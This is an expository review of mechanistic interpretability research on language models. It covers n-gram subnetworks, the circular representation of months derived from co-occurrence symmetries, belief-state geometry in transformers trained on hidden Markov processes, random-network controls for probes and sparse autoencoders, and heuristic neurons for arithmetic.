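A language model can make the same predictions as a table of n-gram counts without storing one. The n-gram heads, for example, produce n-gram predictions for languages that have no entry in any table of training counts. The regressions by Michaelov and colleagues fitted almost equally well when the counts came from a dataset other than the model's training data, so a good fit is not evidence that a model has stored the counts of its own training text.

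In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) froze the weights of trained GPT-2 and Pythia models and searched for a subset that would reproduce bigram predictions when all the other weights except the embeddings were set to zero. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights were enough. The subset's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, had a correlation of 0.96 with a bigram table's, compared with 0.63 for the complete model. The largest share of these weights was in the first feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. During training, the subnetworks matched the table best more than 2,000 steps after the complete model's predictions had begun to move away from it.

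A search over millions of weights is such a flexible probe that it can assemble a bigram predictor out of random weights, as long as the embeddings are trained. When Chang and Bergen randomised all of Pythia 1B except its embeddings, a search with no limit on subnetwork size still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. The embeddings alone reached only 0.63.

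Ablation gives better evidence that the small bigram subnetworks matter. Removing a bigram subnetwork hurt the model's predictions about as much as removing a slightly larger set of weights chosen to preserve the model's overall behaviour, while removing random weights in the same layers did almost nothing. However, without its bigram subnetwork, the model just repeated one frequent token. Such general damage shows that the weights are important, but not that they specifically supply bigram probabilities. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the models make hidden bigram predictions as an intermediate step.

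In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured how much two Pythia models use several n-gram statistics. They trained probes for these statistics, then calculated how sensitive the next-token loss is to small changes along each probe's direction, compared with the direction of a probe trained on random labels. In the larger model, the loss was sensitive to the unigram direction from early in training. For a trigram measure that discounts how common the individual words are, the difference from the random-label direction stayed close to zero.

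A model with a billion weights is too small to hold a complete copy of the table that Magnusson and colleagues built for sequences of up to six tokens. The table takes up 797 gigabytes even without its rarest entries, whereas the weights take up two gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. When the researchers supplied the table's predictions as an extra input throughout training, a model of that size improved as much as it would have with 57% more computation. This suggests that ordinary training had not already made the same information easily available to the model. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues argue that transformers "simulate retrieval through computation", using their early layers to piece together common names and phrases. Their module, Engram, instead looks up a learned vector for the last few tokens, and a gate suppresses the vector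 when it conflicts with the wider context. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two Engram layers, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), so at least one recent model contains a table indexed by word sequences, though the table holds learned vectors instead of counts.

An explicit table also makes distribution shift easier to handle. Legal documents use different word sequences from general web text, and Magnusson and colleagues adjusted for this without retraining by mixing one part of a legal table with three parts of the general one. Error fell on legal, mathematical and biomedical tests, but the share of correct answers rose on average only for law and mathematics. An ordinary transformer has no separate table to change, so it must learn the new statistics from further training or from the text in its prompt.

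## Months of the year arranged in a circle

Unlike an n-gram table, a co-occurrence table ignores word order and counts how often two words appear near each other. For the names of the months, after adjusting for how common each name is, this count depends mainly on how many months apart the two are. January appears with February about as often as November appears with December. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the activations for the twelve months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B lie around a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used the co-occurrence pattern to explain this circle in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

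Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j together within a window of 16 words. Karkada and colleagues score each pair by

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

The score is 0 for words that appear together as often as expected by chance, and about 0.67 for words that appear together twice as often as that. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the pattern in 17 million words of Wikipedia. When they replaced the score of each pair of months with the average for all pairs separated by the same interval, the averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the scores.

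### From scores to a circle

Algorithms such as word2vec learn an embedding for each word, adjusting these vectors until their dot products (multiply matching entries, then add) come close to the scores. Suppose the score of months i and j were exactly 1 + cos(2π(i−j)/12). Give each month an angle θᵢ = 2πi/12, which is 30° per month. Since the cosine of a difference splits into products,

score = 1 + cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ

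This is the dot product of (1, cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ) and (1, cos θⱼ, sin θⱼ).

| Month | Angle | Vector | Score with January |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30° | (1, 0.87, 0.50) | 2 |
| February | 60° | (1, 0.50, 0.87) | 1.87 |
| April | 120° | (1, −0.50, 0.87) | 1 |
| July | 210° | (1, −0.87, −0.50) | 0 |

The first entry is the same for every month, and the other two are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Any other vectors with the same dot products are a rotated or mirrored copy of these, so the scores determine the shape.

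Real scores don't follow a single cosine. But any score that depends only on the interval around a 12-month cycle is a constant plus a sum of cosines, with one to six cycles a year. Each cosine splits in the same way and adds its own pair of coordinates, in which the months go round once, twice and so on. (The six-cycle wave needs only one coordinate, since it just alternates.) The theorem of Karkada and colleagues states this for n words on any evenly spaced grid that wraps around, in any number of dimensions. In simplified form, the embedding of the word at position x is

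w(x) = √(2/n) × [√λ₁ cos(k₁x), √λ₁ sin(k₁x), √λ₂ cos(k₂x), √λ₂ sin(k₂x), …]

where the k's are the waves that fit the grid and each λ is the strength of that wave in the scores.

The theorem assumes that Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ depends only on distance, that the words are evenly spaced, and that the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table of scores. The simple version also assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, because a table of dot products between vectors can't have any. Wikipedia's table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues therefore prove a version that drops this assumption but requires the positive and negative parts of the table each to have the symmetry.

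For months, the score falls roughly exponentially with the interval, which makes λ proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), where σ sets how slowly the score falls. Slow waves are therefore the strongest, so a plot of the two directions in which the months vary most shows the once-a-year circle. The next direction adds a twice-a-year wave, which bends the circle into the shape of a Pringle. With perfect symmetry, the two directions of each circle would be equally strong. Storan and colleagues measured strengths of 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second, so the symmetry in real text is only approximate.

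### Months, years and places in real models

Karkada and colleagues compared the predictions with word embeddings fitted to 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. The month circle appeared in both. The main exception was May, which was out of place in the word embeddings because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, the same distortion persisted through all the layers when the prompt was just the word, but faded when the prompt was "The month of the year is May". When Storan and colleagues counted only the 16% of occurrences of "may" that looked like dates, the average match between predicted and actual month vectors rose from 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

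Unlike months, years don't repeat in a cycle, so a variant of the theorem predicts an open curve with ripples. The years 1700 to 2020 followed such a curve, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years are not interchangeable with others.

The theory also helps explain why a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, as Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2024. A probe can approximate a coordinate by adding up waves, and the slow waves that matter most are the strongest in the embedding. Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error of the best such probe shrinks at least as fast as about r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components it uses and D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. They confirmed the rate on the years 1900 to 2020 but did not test it on cities.

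For geography, Karkada and colleagues used the 48 contiguous US states. They compared word embeddings, the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B with a model in which co-occurrence depends only on distance. In all four, the strongest components varied slowly across the map. This is weaker evidence than the months provide, because the states are unevenly spaced, the model's two parameters were chosen by eye, and the components match only in general appearance. They also left out Gemma's strongest component, which picked out states whose names take two tokens, such as New York.

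*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) provides independent support. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. When the network had 1,000 dimensions to represent these words, it arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" on the December side. As they gave it more dimensions, the circle disappeared, because the network could store each month separately. They also point out that a circle does not prove there is a pattern in the counts. Networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) form circles even when no two inputs are correlated, because sines and cosines are useful for the calculation.

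### Removing the months' own counts

Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle after they deleted the scores between months, even though the derivation above uses only those scores. They set each month–month count to its chance value, which makes the score 0, and left all the other counts alone. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but they edited the table of counts rather than the text. They then fitted embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. With May left out of the analysis, the months were in the right order around the circle, and their dot products were close to the deleted scores.

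The information survives in other words. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" the other way round. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, the time of year t, which is never written down but affects how likely many words are. Suppose word i peaks at time tᵢ and its probability varies over the year as

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + 0.8 cos(2π(t − tᵢ)/12)]

so that it is 1.8 times as common as average at its peak and 0.2 times as common six months later. If words occur independently once the season is given, averaging over the year gives

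P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × [1 + 0.32 cos(2π(tᵢ − tⱼ)/12)]

Two words that peak at the same time of year co-occur 1.32 times as often as expected by chance, and two that peak half a year apart co-occur 0.68 times as often. This dependence on the interval, which the theorem had to assume, is now a result.

The latent variable also explains why deleting the month–month scores has so little effect. If N seasonal words are spread evenly over the year, the strength of the once-a-year wave in the full table grows in proportion to N, while the block of month–month scores stays at 12 by 12. With 1,200 seasonal words, deleting the block changes the table by about 1% of the wave's strength. An embedding with limited dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns, so it keeps the wave and largely restores the missing scores. An embedding with as many dimensions as words would preserve the deletion.

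Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation on small tables, again leaving out the month–month scores. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Seasonality is one latent variable that can shape a network's activations. Belief states, a network's continually updated probabilities for the hidden state behind its data, are another such geometric object.

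### Chords and other symmetries

Moving every month forward by the same number of places leaves the scores unchanged. The twelve possible moves form a group, a set of moves that can be combined and undone. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theorem to other groups. They showed that if the scores satisfy M(gx, gy) = M(x, y) for every move g and every pair of words x and y, the entries of the embeddings come from the group's irreducible representations. These are the simplest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the moves. For the months, the irreducible representations are the waves already described.

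Their main new example is music. The 24 major and minor chords can be changed in two ways, by shifting all the notes up by the same amount or by turning a chord upside down, which swaps major and minor. Unlike shifts of the calendar, these moves give different results in different orders, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. Storan and colleagues counted which chords occur close together in 371 chorales by Bach. A table with the full symmetry has only 19 independent values, but it accounted for 82% of the variation in the scores. Requiring only that shifts make no difference allows 26 values, which raised the figure to 83%. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close.

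The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor. In the strongest pair of dimensions, moving a chord up a semitone rotates it by 150°. A fifth is seven semitones, so it rotates a chord by 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart therefore end up next to each other, an arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths. The predicted and actual positions matched at 0.98 on average, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords.

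That figure overstates how well the theory predicts, because the predictions take their strengths from the same table that produces the embeddings. In a better test, which used separate chorales, 12 chorales were enough to predict the embeddings of unseen ones at 0.89 when the symmetry was imposed, compared with about 50 when using the raw counts. Storan and colleagues also found the circle of fifths in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, but there they estimated the strengths from the model's own activations. That result shows that the network has the symmetry, but not that the symmetry came from the chord counts.

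### What language models do with the circle

Engels and colleagues tested directly whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Four months from January is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the month's activation to another month's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The models therefore use the circle to identify the month, and Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle was the basic unit of the calculation.

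Later work contradicts the idea that the model finds the answer by moving round the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B handles "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers turn into February. Copying the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and copying in the other direction made it answer 14 (or sometimes 114). At this stage the model also represented the sums 9 and 21 differently, although both lead to September and would share a point on the circle. The sum appears by layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The earlier experiment is compatible with this, since changing the starting month changes the answer however the model computes it.

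Causal evidence supports the circle near the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a closed curve through the months at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved the activation along the curve, the model's answers went through the months in order, whereas on a straight line between two months the answers jumped. They got the same result for days of the week. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the weekday experiment at layer 2 and found that the change came in steps, with little near each day and a rapid shift in between. They also found that the space between two days did not represent the time of day. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved a day by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and moving the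 activation along the ring hardly affected the hour the model predicted. At least for weekdays, the evidence favours seven separate points that happen to be in a ring.

A model can also have the circle without being able to use it for arithmetic. GPT-2 has the circle, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 10 of 144 month questions correctly. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2-7B, the geometry of the months forms long before the model can step through them. This is what we would expect if the circle comes from co-occurrence and the arithmetic is learned separately.

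### When the statistics change

Changing the training data can change the geometry. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) compares three models, one of them trained on text with a hidden variable whose values form a ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders of those values, the true order gave the best-fitting circle only in that model.

The type of text matters too. Language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere that roughly matches the sky, and Storan and colleagues looked for the source of this arrangement in astronomy books. In four observing guides totaling 131,000 words, objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together in the text (correlations of 0.22 to 0.45). In a Wikipedia sample 130 times as large, the correlation was 0.01, probably because most of the names there have other meanings. They chose the four guides from 24 books because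 they passed this test, so the result shows only that some texts have the pattern.

The deletion experiment suggests that the month circle would survive the loss of any small set of counts and that only a change affecting much of the vocabulary would destroy it. But Karkada and colleagues experimented only on word embeddings, and they changed the counts before fitting the embeddings. They did not test an already trained language model under a distribution shift.

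Even an intact circle would not prevent a model from making errors under such a shift. In Australian text, the ski season falls in the middle of the year. Under the latent-variable model, moving the peak of every weather word by six months leaves the scores between months, and therefore the circle, unchanged. However, a snow word that peaks in December would go from appearing with "December" 1.32 times as often as chance to 0.68 times. A model trained on northern text would still have the months in the right order but would predict snow in the wrong months for Australian text.

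## Belief states in transformers trained on hidden Markov processes

In the simple model of the months, the time of year stays the same throughout a passage. Other hidden quantities change as a text goes on, so a good predictor has to learn how they change. The standard model of such data is a hidden Markov process. At each step, the process produces a token and either stays in its current hidden state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

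Suppose a diary mentions one item of clothing a day. On cold days the word is "coat" with probability 0.8 and "hat" with probability 0.2, and on warm days it is the other way round. The weather is the same as the day before with probability 0.9. A reader who starts with no idea of the weather sees "coat" on Monday. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Monday was cold is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

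and the probability that Tuesday will be cold is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The pair (0.74, 0.26) is a belief state, the probabilities of the hidden states given everything seen so far. It is all the reader needs to predict the next word.

| Words so far | Probability that the next day is cold | Probability that the next word is "coat" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| coat | 0.74 | 0.64 |
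| coat, coat | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| coat, hat | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| hat, coat | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The last two rows contain the same words in a different order, and they lead to different beliefs because recent words affect the belief more. A long run of "coat" raises the probability of a cold day only to about 0.87, since the weather can always change overnight. The process has two hidden states, but the reader can reach an unlimited number of belief states. No n-gram table reproduces the predictions exactly, because every earlier word still affects them slightly.

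One formula covers both steps. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of producing token x and moving to state j, starting from state i. If the belief before the token is the row of numbers η, the belief afterwards is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

For "coat", the rows of the table are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying the starting values (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum gives (0.74, 0.26) again.

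### The Mess3 experiment

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3 and looked for belief states inside it. Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then produces the token that matches its state with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

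A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. If an observer's belief starts in the middle, seeing an A moves it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). An A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle on the A side, and B and C do the same on their own sides. Each new token applies one of these maps again, so each small triangle contains three smaller ones. The reachable beliefs therefore form a fractal, a shape that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could calculate this shape before looking at the network.

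The transformer had four layers and learned only to predict the next token. Its residual stream, the activations that each layer reads and adds to, had 64 numbers per token. For every possible input, the researchers computed the exact belief and recorded the activations after the last layer. They used regression to fit a linear probe that predicts the belief from the activations. When they plotted the probe's predictions for all the inputs, the points closely reproduced the fractal, with an average squared error of 0.0004.

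The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell along with the network's prediction error. A regression fitted to only 20% of the inputs did about as well on the other 80%. Shai and colleagues also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so that the targets still formed a fractal but no longer matched the right sequences. The regression then put every point at the centre of the triangle. This rules out the possibility that a linear map from 64 dimensions could produce the fractal from any activations.

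In Mess3, beliefs that are close together also lead to similar next-token predictions, so the fractal might reflect only those predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a transformer on a second process, which repeats a cycle of two random bits and a third bit that is 1 when exactly one of the first two is 1. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit helps determine the third. The process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the corresponding distances in the network, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. The network therefore represented information about later tokens as well as the next one. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

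*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs, and notes that recurrent networks contain the same geometry. Transformers don't have to represent beliefs linearly, though. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without doing so.

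### Whether the network uses its belief states

Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs could be decoded, but did not test how changing them affected the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran this test on the same trained Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They shifted the activations by the amount that, according to the probe, should produce a chosen belief, then compared the network's next-token probabilities with the correct ones for that belief.

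| How the researchers chose the directions | Squared error in reading beliefs | Squared error in the output after changing them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for directions that control the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe that read the beliefs best had almost no control over the output. Its plane was nearly at right angles to the one that did control it. The reason lies in the weight that regression gives to each independent direction of variation in the activations:

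weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty)

Suppose one direction has variance 5 and covariance 0.5 with the belief, and another has variance 0.00000001 and covariance 0.000001. Without a penalty, the probe's weights are 0.1 and 100, so the nearly constant direction dominates them. A penalty of 0.1 leaves the first weight at about 0.098 and cuts the second to 0.00001. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by testing interventions, because choosing it by the probe's accuracy alone would favour the wrong directions.

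The network therefore uses a plane from which the beliefs can be read. But the edit came just before the output layer, and in Mess3 the belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so the edit would have the same effect there whether the network stored a belief or a prediction. The experiment also does not show whether the earlier layers do anything like the diary reader's update.

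A transformer may not need such an update. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on another three-state process. It attended mostly to a few recent tokens, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. This is closer to a smoothed n-gram rule than to step-by-step updating. They also gave sequences from 75 hidden Markov processes to 12 pretrained language models. As the sequences got longer, the models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones, but no single known algorithm matched them across all the processes and lengths.

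### What an untrained network already contains

A probe can succeed because of the input, without the network having learned anything. In the diary example, give "coat" the value 1 and "hat" the value −1. After two days, the probability that the third is cold is

0.5 + 0.201 × (second word) + 0.134 × (first word)

This reproduces the two-word rows of the table, so a linear probe can read the belief from anything that preserves the two words. A transformer with random weights preserves a lot of information about recent tokens. The random-network control therefore repeats the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, and only the difference between the two results counts as an effect of training.

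*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) applied this control to two-layer transformers trained on processes with four hidden states and six tokens. The processes differed in how clearly the tokens revealed the state. The figures below measure how far the decoded beliefs were from the true ones, so lower is better.

| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens, no network |
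|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Moderately | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Hardly at all | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made no reliable difference, and a probe given only the last four tokens did as well or better. (The numbers in the bottom row are small partly because the beliefs hardly change when the tokens are only weakly related to the state.) Yet the trained networks predicted tokens almost as well as possible, so they had learned to use this information to make predictions.

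X also sorted the activations into four clusters and counted the moves between them to estimate the hidden process's transition probabilities. When the tokens revealed the state clearly, the untrained network's estimate was nearly as good as the trained network's, with an error of 0.120 compared with 0.114. When the tokens revealed the state moderately clearly, training reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221. When they revealed almost nothing, both networks did about as badly as random labels.

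These results show that a high probe score, even for something as abstract as a belief, is weak evidence of learning until someone has tried the same probe on random weights. They don't overturn the Mess3 finding, because the processes were different and the match in Mess3 improved during training. An untrained network might also place beliefs in roughly the right region but miss the finer levels of a fractal.

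### The search for belief states in natural language

Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English, so researchers can't compute the correct beliefs and fit a probe to them. They can instead look for the shape that beliefs should fill, called a simplex, which is a triangle for three states and a tetrahedron for four.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplexes in the language model Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

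x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + constant

Almost all the z's are zero for any one token. Each direction d, together with its z, is a feature. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. Levinson took an existing autoencoder with 16,384 features, grouped features whose directions lay close to a common subspace, and fitted a simplex to each group. Thirteen groups looked like simplexes with three or four corners.

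A triangular shape alone is weak evidence that the model represents beliefs, because three features that respond to formal, casual and legal writing could mark out the corners even if the model never represented a mixture of the three. If the position within the simplex is a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the thirteen groups passed this test, some only near the corners and others only in the interior. According to the reported figures, none of three control groups of randomly chosen features passed, although one table caption says that one did.

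Only one group also had some success in an intervention. Its corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person writing. When Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner, another language model judged that the new text fitted that corner 42% of the time, the highest score, but one of the random groups reached 36%. The judge seldom recognised the second-person corner even in unedited text. The group also failed in the interior of the triangle, where a belief would be divided between states and the mixture should matter most. The group with the most consistent predictive advantage had 26 features and no clear meaning. Levinson points out that combining so many features could improve predictions even if no belief were involved, and describes the findings as preliminary.

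*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* gets around the lack of a known list of hidden states by creating a hidden variable. The experimenter had the language model Gemma-2-2B generate 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated feature directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. The experimenter could calculate Gemma's token probabilities under each direction, and so could use Bayes' rule to compute the exact belief about the active direction at every token. The experimenter then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

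A linear probe on this model accounted for 49% of the variation in the correct beliefs. It picked the true state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. A control model, trained on text in which the variable jumped between all eight states at random, scored 41% and 52% on the same documents. Most of the probe's success therefore came from the model having learned how each state affects the text, and only a small part from it having learned how the states follow one another. The two models did equally well before a document's first change of state, when information about the ring doesn't help, which supports attributing the difference between them to the first model having learned the ring.

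The average activations for the eight states formed the ring mentioned in the discussion of months, a clear circle in the correct order. Averaging could produce such a circle automatically, because activations just after a switch may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. To check for this, the experimenter used only the text before the first switch. The circle disappeared from the two main directions of variation, but a weaker one remained in another plane, where it accounted for 38% of the variation between the states. The experiment did not include an intervention, so it shows that the beliefs and the ring can be decoded, but not that the model uses them.

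### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The search in Gemma also depends on whether sparse autoencoders find things the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well it helped identify the tokens on which the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, trained and random networks scored similarly. The scores fell to about chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, which suggests that the random networks were preserving token identity.

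In an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Such features are easy to describe, so they score well. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. They claim only that the usual average scores don't show what trained models have learned, not that autoencoders miss it.

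Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. The constraint leaves room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction. When the random directions were fixed, the editing score dropped to around 0.6, but the features were still about as good at identifying concepts such as the topic of a news story.

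Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the common features, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the rare features. Like Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluation methods, not sparse autoencoders in general.

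Other measurements do separate trained networks from random ones. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the input of a feed-forward layer and another on its output, then measured how strongly each output feature responded to small changes in each input feature. Far fewer of these links were strong in trained Pythia models than in randomised copies. The difference appeared with ordinary autoencoders, but was larger when they trained the autoencoders to keep the number of strong links low. A random network can pass along information about words, but there is no reason to expect it to compute each output feature from just a few input features. So far they have tested this only on single layers of fairly small models.

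Levinson's control groups do not replace this comparison because they came from the same autoencoder and trained model as the thirteen candidates. They show what random grouping produces, but not what an untrained Gemma would produce.

### When the process changes

Belief states handle changes in the hidden state well. If the weather turns warm, a few mentions of "hat" correct the diary reader's belief. A change in the process itself is harder to handle. If each day became equally likely to be cold or warm, regardless of the day before, earlier words would not help predict the next one, and "coat" would always have probability 0.5. A reader who still assumed that the weather usually lasts would give "coat" a probability of 0.70 after two mentions of it.

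Large language models can adjust to some changes of this kind from context. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of 1,000 random numbers with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, then switched the mean to 700. The average of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread widened at the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations for different means lay along a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line from one mean towards another made the predictions too spread out halfway, while moving them along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

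By contrast, a small transformer trained on one fixed process can memorise the probabilities of the process instead of inferring them from each sequence, as Dai and colleagues point out. If those probabilities later change, it has not been trained to revise them.

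## Rules of thumb in arithmetic and orbit prediction

A network that doesn't track belief states can still predict well with a collection of heuristics, rules that work on many inputs without computing the answer in general. The n-gram rules for text are heuristics. In arithmetic, a partial rule can be exact. For example, a number ending in 6 minus a smaller number ending in 8 always gives an answer ending in 8.

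Several partial rules together can single out one answer. Take 226 − 68 = 158:

| What the rule uses | What it concludes | Answers it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A number in the 220s minus one in the 60s | The answer is between 150 and 180 | 150, 151, … 180 |
| Last digits 6 and 8 | The answer ends in 8 | 8, 18, … 158, … |
| Remainders 1 and 2 after division by 3 | The answer leaves remainder 2 | 2, 5, … 158, … |

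Suppose each rule adds one point to every answer it favours. Then 168 gets two points (range and last digit), 152 gets two (range and remainder), and only 158 gets three. A language model similarly adds up a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The right answer only needs the highest total, so no single rule has to identify it.

### Finding the rules in single neurons

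In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such rules in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used problems that apply one of the four basic operations to two whole numbers up to 300. These models represent each number in that range as a single token. The search for the mechanism used only problems that the model answered correctly.

They began by patching activations from other sums, such as 21 + 17, into a run on 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. The output of each such layer is a sum over its neurons,

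output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where aₙ is the activation of neuron n on this input and vₙ is a fixed vector that raises the logits of certain tokens. Patching the neurons one at a time showed that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for nearly all of the model's performance. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operation.

To classify a neuron, Nikankin and colleagues compared it with a list of candidate rules. If k arithmetic problems fit a rule, they took the k problems on which the neuron was most active and counted how many fit the rule. The neuron matched the rule if at least 60% did. For rules about the answer, they instead ranked problems by the neuron's activation multiplied by the logit that its vector gives the correct answer. One neuron in layer 24, for example, was active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of those numbers.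 Other neurons responded to remainders, digit patterns, two identical numbers or, in division, a small set of answers.

This procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, and the researchers could not identify a pattern in the other 9%. As with Nguyen's n-gram rules, a long list of candidates makes a match easier to find, and a 60% overlap allows many exceptions. Experiments that change the network are therefore needed to support the 91% figure.

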